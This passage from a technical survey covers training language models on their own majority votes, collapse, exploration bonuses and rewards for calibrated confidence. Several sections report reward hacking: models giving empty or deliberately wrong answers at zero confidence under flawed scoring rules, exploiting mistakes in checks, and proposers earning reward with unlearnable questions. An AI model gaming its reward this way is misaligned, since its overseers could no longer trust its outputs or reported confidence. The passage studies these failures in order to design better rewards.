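Measurements on five models agreed with this account. The expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from reference answers, within the margin of error. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76, but the update made right answers more likely on 82% of those. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards also preserved the update's direction. The direction was lost when the same share was reversed by a common rule, which selected the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

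Learning can carry over from one question to another. When Wilson et al. trained a model on majority votes among its sampled answers, its majority answers to new problems changed from wrong to right about three times as often as chance variation between samples would explain. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were almost all wrong. The model soon got none of those 32 right, but it improved on two other tests.

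The agreement applies to single updates, not whole training runs. Training with reference answers still ended with higher majority accuracy on new problems. Wilson and colleagues also expect majority voting to fail when the same error affects many questions, as with widespread misconceptions. Repeated sampling misses these errors too.

### Collapse

Training a model on its own majority votes eventually makes it worse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on reference answers on three tests. Later, accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. Since the vote reward is the average share of samples that agree, this is direct evidence of growing overconfidence. They also varied four settings across five label-free rewards, and performance eventually fell with nearly every combination. With the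 most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a spinning wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the model's samples agreed. Sample agreement would give these answers a confidence of 1, and their semantic entropy would be 0.

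Rewards based on token probabilities also fail by distorting response length. A response's raw probability shrinks as it gets longer, and rewarding it produced overly brief answers in experiments by He and colleagues. Models trained on entropy averaged over tokens had the opposite problem and filled their responses with repetition, which lowers the average. For example, if a 20-token answer has an entropy of 1 bit per token, adding 80 repetitive tokens with 0.05 bits each lowers the average to 0.24 bits. Self-certainty also produced longer responses in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, but they describe the added text as more detailed reasoning.

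The number of training problems matters a great deal. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some parameters affect all questions in the same way, for example by making a certain number more likely as an answer. In Ding's simplest model, each question has two possible answers and three samples. If the favored answer has probability $p$, the average pull towards it is

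$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 on one question and answer B a probability of 0.6 on another. Both pulls are 0.048, so they cancel out in the shared parameters. If a chance drift towards A then raises A to 0.65 on the first question and lowers B to 0.55 on the second, the pull towards A grows to 0.068 and the pull towards B shrinks to 0.025, so the drift continues. If both probabilities start at 0.9 instead, a drift to 0.92 for A and 0.88 for B changes the pulls to 0.062 and 0.080, and the stronger pull towards B reverses the drift. A small drift continues when the starting probability is below about 0.79 and reverses when it is above.

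Each question becomes safe once its own training carries it past that boundary. With more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the updates and takes longer to become safe, while the common drift grows as fast as before. Collapse therefore begins above a critical number of questions,

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\bigl(F^*/F(p)\bigr)},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the chance drift, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each question, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest possible pull. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. Starting all questions at 0.7 instead of 0.6 raises it about fivefold.

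Simulations confirmed these relationships. Ding also tested the mechanism on a small transformer, where removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back. But the numerical predictions for the transformer underestimated collapse and were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) attributes the rise and fall in accuracy to a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence, and finds that the benefit depends heavily on the starting model's entropy. This fits Ding's theory, in which uncertain models collapse with fewer questions. Ding and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, whereas more than 80% of the rewards for a reasoning model of the same size stayed accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapse also gained more from ordinary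 training with reference answers. A short training run on votes could therefore help developers choose which base model to train, using less than a fifth of the compute of full training runs.

### Slowing the feedback

Collapse reinforces itself because the model's latest answers become its next training targets. *Co-rewarding* (2025) weakens this link by comparing answers across rephrased versions of a question. Voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. The method makes collapse harder but does not rule it out, because a model that answers 0 to everything would still give the same answer to every rephrasing.

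*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the votes among a model's samples to train its stated confidence as well as its answers. If 60% of samples give an answer, the target confidence for that answer is 0.6, and the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. The stated confidence can then preserve the uncertainty that training on the majority answer removes from the samples. But if the votes came from the current model, the target would rise to 1 as its samples came to agree. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model could end up giving one wrong answer with a confidence near 1.

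The method therefore takes its targets from a stored record of earlier answers, which it updates slowly. This delays the loss of information but does not prevent it. Suppose the record gives an answer a share of 0.6, and all new samples give that same answer. If each update moves the recorded share a tenth of the way to the current share, the target reaches only 0.86 after ten updates.

On trivia questions, this training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.735 to 0.226 and raised its accuracy from 24.1% to 26.5%. On SimpleQA, the ECE fell from 0.906 to 0.352, but accuracy was only 3.5%, so the model remained far too confident. Agreement among samples is a poor training target when a model keeps giving the same wrong answers.

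A check outside the model avoids this problem. He and colleagues had a model write arithmetic expressions that reach a given number and then check its own answers, which is much easier than finding them. Rewarding the model based on these checks worked better than using an entropy-based reward. The checks became less accurate at first, as the model exploited mistakes in them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising throughout.

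### The noisy TV

The opposite strategy is to seek uncertainty. An agent that learns by trial and error needs an incentive to try unfamiliar things, so a common method gives it an exploration bonus for seeing things it predicted badly. In a maze, the bonus draws the agent into new rooms and fades as it learns what they contain.

This fails if one room has a television that shows random noise. The agent cannot learn to predict the next image, so the bonus never fades, and the agent may keep watching instead of exploring. Suppose the bonus is the log loss. The agent earns 1 bit the first time it sees a door that could be either of two colors, and nothing after that. If it watches a screen that turns black or white at random, it earns 1 bit at every look, or 100 bits after 100 looks. Burda and colleagues tested this "noisy TV" problem in a virtual maze in 2018 and found that the television drastically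 slowed learning.

Text contains plenty of similar noise, such as passwords, serial numbers and lottery results. A developer who trained a language model on the highest-entropy text would select a lot of this noise.

### Subtracting what cannot be learned

One remedy is to reward only the uncertainty that learning could remove. In 2011 Houlsby and colleagues proposed Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which chooses the questions with the highest mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters. This is the epistemic part of the ensemble formula given earlier. For example, if half the members of an ensemble are certain that the capital of Kazakhstan is Astana and the other half are certain that it is Almaty, BALD gives the question a high score.

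| Question | Predictive entropy (bits) | Members' average entropy (bits) | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next line in a record of fair coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Selection by entropy cannot distinguish the two questions, but BALD selects the one about the capital. The earlier criticisms of mutual information also apply to BALD, including that ensemble disagreement depends on how the models are trained. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* adds that BALD is best understood as an approximate measure of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. This makes it useful for choosing data but not ideal, because some parameters have little effect on the predictions that matter.

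Ensembles are expensive for language models. A cheaper approach compares the model in training with a single reference model. Mindermann and colleagues (2022) train a small reference model on separate data and select examples by

$$\text{excess loss} = -\log_2 p_{\text{current}}(y \mid x) + \log_2 p_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x).$$

In the table, the reference model knows the capital of Kazakhstan, and both models know the capital of France.

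| Text | Current loss (bits) | Reference loss (bits) | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next toss in a record of fair coin tosses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana" | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "The capital of France is Lyon" | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |

Selecting by loss alone would pick the false sentence about France, because a good model gives errors low probability. Selecting by excess loss would pick the only sentence the model could learn from. On a large collection of mislabeled clothing photographs, Mindermann and colleagues needed 18 times fewer training steps with this method than with random selection. In *Rho-1* (2024), Lin and colleagues applied the idea to individual tokens. They trained a reference model on high-quality text, then trained the language model only on tokens with high excess loss. Training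 this way on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text raised accuracy on nine mathematics tasks by up to 30 percentage points.

The method depends on how good the reference model is. If the reference predicts the capital of Kazakhstan as poorly as the model being trained, the excess loss is 0 and the method treats the sentence as noise. The method can also mistake noise for something worth learning, which happens with a record of coin tosses if the reference has memorized it and so has a loss of 0 on the tosses. Mindermann and colleagues train the reference on separate data to prevent this memorization.

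### Correcting a confidence reward

A similar subtraction can keep a confidence reward from favoring clichés. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for text to which it assigned high probability and found that its writing became less varied and more formulaic. In theory, the best policy under that reward always picks the most probable token.

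Their correction compares two versions of a model, a generalist and a specialist that has also trained on good writing. If a token has probability $p_g$ under the generalist and $p_s$ under the specialist, its reward is

$$\ln p_s + k\,(1-p_s)^\lambda \ln\frac{p_s}{p_g}.$$

The last logarithm is the amount by which the generalist's loss exceeds the specialist's. The setting $\lambda$ controls how quickly the correction fades for probable tokens. With $k = \lambda = 1$, the correction can reverse the order of two tokens.

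| Token | $p_s$ | $p_g$ | Confidence reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| A word typical of good writing | 0.2 | 0.02 | −1.61 | 0.23 |

On a test of long-form writing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83.1 after training on examples. Further training raised the score to 84.5 with the confidence reward and to 86.3 with the corrected version. On literature and arts, the scores were 63.1, 64.6 and 67.8. Language models judged the writing, so part of the gain may reflect their biases. The method also requires a collection of good writing to train the specialist.

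### Models that choose their own questions

Some systems combine both uses of uncertainty. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model, the proposer, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers each one several times. The solver is rewarded for answers that match the majority vote. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise, so it learns to avoid questions that are too easy or too hard. A similar system, R-Zero, rewards questions that bring the solver's confidence close to 50%.

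This training raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79.1% to 94.8%, compared with 82.6% for a reward that only checked the format. On linear equations, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 60.0%, compared with 55.3% for the format reward.

Arithmetic questions have one right answer, so disagreement usually means the solver made a mistake. On other topics, the proposer could earn its reward with a "noisy TV" question, such as "Pick a number from 1 to 10." The solver's answers would vary even though it had nothing to learn. Majority-vote training would then make the solver pick the same number every time, and the question would stop earning a reward. This would look like learning, but the solver's answers would only have become less varied. More generally, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the parts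 of such a system may adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stagnates or declines.

The simplest exploration bonus rewards a language model for high entropy in its output. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which this bonus, without any reward for right answers, improved a small Qwen mathematics model by 27.4% on MATH500. According to Agarwal and colleagues, continued training with only this bonus eventually made the model collapse. Lowering entropy also improved Qwen models, so an early gain is weak evidence for either raising or lowering it. An entropy bonus also cannot distinguish a new approach to a problem from a new wording of the same approach.

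Uncertainty can instead guide which questions people should answer for the model. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies training in which some questions get correct answers and the rest rely on majority votes among the model's samples. Correct answers help most where the vote is wrong, but the samples may agree completely on such questions, so selection by entropy would miss them. An idealized strategy used the correct answers to find the wrong votes, which isn't possible in practice without checking the votes first. On a Phi model trained without a KL penalty, this strategy reached a much higher peak than the others, although it too tended to collapse later.

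## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Training a model on its own majority votes makes it more confident whether or not it is right, because nothing outside the model checks that confidence. Reference answers allow such a check. The model writes an answer and states its confidence, a program grades the answer against the reference, and the reward depends on both the grade and the stated confidence.

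### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Let $q$ be the stated confidence, and let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is the correctness-only reward minus the Brier score for that answer:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as shown earlier. The expected reward is therefore

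$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Stating confidence $q = p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model can also increase its expected reward by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% likely to be right | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 60% likely to be right | 1 | 0.20 |
| 30% likely to be right | 0.3 | 0.09 |
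| Certainly wrong | 0 | 0 |

A correctness-only reward would give 0.6 in both of the first two rows, so overconfidence would cost nothing.

The Brier score alone would not work as a reward. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward for stating that confidence is $-p(1-p)$. This is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and a certainly wrong answer is much easier to write. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its ECE was a perfect 0 even though its accuracy was also 0.

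### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of them the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE |
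|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Correctness-only training lowered the ECE on HotpotQA but raised it on the other tasks. After this training, nearly all the model's stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1. The ECE fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose by 23 points. Accuracy hardly changed on the other tasks, so the extra confidence raised the ECE. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B, correctness-only training slightly raised the ECE on HotpotQA too, from 0.34 to 0.36.

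RLCR also improved discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA compared with 0.50 after correctness-only training. This means the model had not learned to state its average accuracy every time.

Under the RLCR prompt, the model analyzes what might be wrong with its answer before it states a confidence. This analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. Prompting the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. Leaving the analysis out cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

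### Rewards that favor wrong answers

The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but it does not combine as well with a reward for correctness. With natural logarithms, an accurate confidence earns an expected

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns almost exactly 0, so on any question where the model's best answer is less than 65% likely to be right, it does better by giving a wrong one. Doubling the weight of the Brier score has the same effect below 50%.

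| Chance that the answer is right | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this problem confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards avoid it. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. If stating the true probability is always best, the expected reward for doing so is

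$$V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p), \qquad V'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

The terms with $f'$ and $g'$ cancel out because no small change in the stated confidence can improve the expected reward. An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never has a lower expected reward, provided that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. The right answer's advantage is smallest near $q = 0$, so the condition only needs to be checked there. RLCR meets it, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at that point. The doubled Brier score does not, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The log score also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as $q$ approaches 0.

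Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
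| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

On HotpotQA, the two flawed rewards did the most damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That may be reasonable when the model has little chance of being right, but the cutoff of 50% or 65% here is an unintended result of the reward formula.

A flawed reward does not always cause this behavior. On BigMath, the doubled Brier score did almost no harm. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the log score on HotpotQA, and it still reached 59.5% accuracy. But in an artificial game where the model had to predict random draws from very few examples, the log score led it to give an invalid answer nearly every time, while RLCR produced real predictions. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when such hacking occurs. They found no sign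 of it when they gave the log score a much smaller weight of about 0.19. At that weight, a deliberately wrong answer increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

Rewards that pass the test can still penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. RLCR penalizes them equally. Another reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers this expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. Under RLCR, both lower it by 0.04. As expected, models trained with rewards that penalize overconfidence more were generally less overconfident. However, accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33% with this second reward, compared with 53% with the correctness-only reward, even though it gives no incentive to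 answer wrongly.

### Penalties with a stated threshold

A model can also show its confidence by choosing whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues' proposal, described earlier, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above the threshold $t$.

RLCR is equivalent to a weighted average of such tests over all thresholds. Tan and colleagues show how to build a confidence reward by giving each threshold a weight $w(t)$. With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, a model that answers whenever $t$ is below $q$ earns

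$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{if right,}\qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{if wrong.}$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Stating a confidence of 0.7 is therefore equivalent to answering in every test with a threshold below 0.7 and abstaining in the others.

Training a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt is hard. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew a random threshold for each training question and applied the matching penalty, but the model learned to ignore the threshold. Its rates of abstention and error stayed about the same whatever threshold was in the prompt.

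*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, right answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers receive −1. At 0.9, they receive 1 and −9. GRPO converts both pairs to 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty can affect training only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

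He and colleagues therefore removed the division, as Damani and colleagues had done for RLCR. Without it, a few questions with a threshold of $t = 0.99$ can dominate an update, because the penalty on each is 99 points. They solved this by multiplying all rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$ and raising $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. The multiplier does not change which choice is best, because it applies equally to all three outcomes.

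With these changes, a single model did learn to adjust to the threshold. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B-Base's abstention rate on eight benchmarks increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still below the 90% required by the highest threshold. A user also learns less from an answer given at one threshold than from a stated confidence, because the answer shows only whether the model's confidence is above the threshold.

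### Confidences that a model rarely states

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push towards that value during training is

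$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $\bar u$ the average over all values. A value that appears in 0.1% of responses thus gets about a hundredth of the push it would get if it appeared in 10%, even if it is the best one to state.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell, but its stated confidences stayed concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

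They address this by starting with supervised training. They sample 50 responses to each question and write a target confidence into each one. The target is halfway between the share of responses that were right and that response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the average target is still 0.6. They balance the examples so that every target value is equally common. The model learns to state the target confidence from all responses, but learns the reasoning and answers only from right ones.

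| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Supervised only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Supervised, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Supervised training alone improved calibration on every task but worsened discrimination on tasks other than mathematics. Combining it with RLCR gave the best results, and adding it to four other reinforcement learning methods improved them too.

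Training can also avoid sampling a confidence number. When the model writes its confidence as text, training has to reward whichever number it sampled. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead reads the confidence from the model's output distribution, so the calibration loss can adjust it directly. For models that choose from fixed options, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Narrow Decision Models* that a proper scoring rule used directly as a loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the random variation that sampling adds to the updates.

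### Accuracy and transfer

Accuracy has often fallen slightly under RLCR, although in theory it should not, because the best policy still gives the answer most likely to be right. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training in nine runs. The first four are from Damani and colleagues, the fifth is from Wang and colleagues, and the last four are from *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). The tests differ between studies, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

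| Model | Training data | Accuracy: correctness-only | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE on other tasks: correctness-only | ECE on other tasks: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
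| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Accuracy on the kind of task used in training was lower with RLCR in eight of the nine runs, usually by about two points or less, but by seven points for the Llama model, possibly because RLCR gives less reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the expected correctness-only reward but only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward, because $p^2$ is nearly flat when $p$ is small.

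Better calibration carried over to other tasks in every run, but only partly, since the ECE on those tasks was still 0.17 to 0.31. Damani and colleagues also added up their model's confidences in different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often well above 1 on other tasks.

Lee and Lee try to improve on RLCR by having the model state a second confidence in its reasoning. Their reward penalizes high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. It also penalizes any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. For the Llama model, this raised accuracy from 52.1% to 56.7% and lowered the ECE on other tasks from 0.28 to 0.19.

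### What the model learns about its own accuracy

A model's confidence may match its accuracy because it can detect its own errors, or because it has learned how often it is right on that kind of question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated these two explanations with ten open-weight models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. Before each model answered a multiple-choice question, they trained it to predict its own accuracy, measured as the probability it gives to the right option. A small classifier produced this prediction from the model's activations, rather than the model stating a number in its text.

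Before training, the models' stated confidences had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics that were not in the training data. The researchers then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, which they define for $M$ options as

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log_2 M}.$$

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it always picks the same one. Consistency can be very different from accuracy. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the three others, including the correct one, 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

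On medical questions, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, even though the model reliably chose the same wrong option on many questions. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The explanation appears to be how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, while the medical test covered topics, such as ophthalmology, that were separate from those in training. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their predictions tracked consistency instead of accuracy. Across all 38,581 test questions, predictions tracked consistency more and accuracy less as the questions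 got further from the training data.

On unfamiliar questions, a model's trained confidence may therefore be little more informative than agreement among repeated samples, and it may miss the same errors. Yax and colleagues point out that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so the two may be indistinguishable from the model's internal state. Their models were small and answered without reasoning, so the result may not fully apply to RLCR, where the model reasons before stating its confidence. If it does apply, it would help explain why RLCR's calibration is so much better on familiar tasks.

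### One number for both kinds of uncertainty

Even with perfect training of this kind, a model learns only how likely the grader is to mark its answer correct. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem does not distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The stated confidence reflects total uncertainty, which depends on the answer key as well as on the model's knowledge.

If a model has narrowed a minor poet's birth year to two equally likely years, it should state a confidence of 0.5 in whichever it gives. It should also state 0.5 when asked to name a princess from *Frozen* if the answer key lists Elsa for half of such questions and Anna for the other half, even though either answer is certain to be valid. A user who sees 0.5 cannot tell whether to look up the answer or accept it.

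RLCR had a similar problem in the random-draw game. The model was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence combined the randomness of the next draw with uncertainty about the underlying probabilities. More draws would reduce only the uncertainty about the probabilities. Training on paired answers, described earlier, can separate the two, but RLCR uses only one result per answer.

An answer key that accepts every valid response would remove part of the ambiguity. Antunes and colleagues allow this by letting a training target be a set of options, any of which counts as correct. The confidence for the *Frozen* question should then be 1.

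### Several answers, each with a probability

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, go further and train a model to list several different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. For $K$ answers, the reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^K a_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^K (q_i - a_i)^2.$$

If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being right, stating a confidence of $q_i = p_i$ maximizes the expected reward, and the answer then adds $p_i - p_i(1-p_i)/K$ to it. Answers that are more likely to be right always add more. For a single answer ($K = 1$), the formula gives $p^2$, the same expected reward as in RLCR.

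The confidences do not have to add up to 1 if several answers can be right. The list can therefore show whether the model does not know the answer or the question has several valid ones, as long as the answer key includes all of them.

| Question | Best confidences for two answers |
|---|---|
| Poet's birth year, with two equally likely candidates | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Next toss of a fair coin | 0.5 and 0.5 |
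| Princess in *Frozen*, key accepts both names | 1 and 1 |
| Princess in *Frozen*, key lists one name at random | 0.5 and 0.5 |

This is only a partial remedy because the questions about the poet's birth year and the coin toss still get the same confidences, although research could settle only the birth year.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers in one response, and compared these with three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The tasks were medical diagnosis, where the answer key can include several conditions; HotpotQA with paragraphs removed; and short programming tasks.

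| | Diagnosis: one answer | Diagnosis: three answers | HotpotQA: one answer | HotpotQA: three answers | Programming: one answer | Programming: three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per set of three | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 55% | 43% | 17% | 19% | 27% | 48% |
| ECE of the top answer | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
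| Tokens per set | 1,378 | 510 | 1,782 | 622 | 518 | 251 |

The model trained to give three answers found more correct ones, and it used less than half as many tokens because it did not have to repeat its reasoning. But its top diagnosis was correct less often, which matters to a user who reads only the first answer.

The three-answer model was also much worse calibrated on HotpotQA than the single-answer model. The right answer was among its three less than 30% of the time, so the confidences should usually have added up to well under 1. Even after training, the model tended to make them add up to 1, which left too little probability for the possibility that all three answers were wrong.
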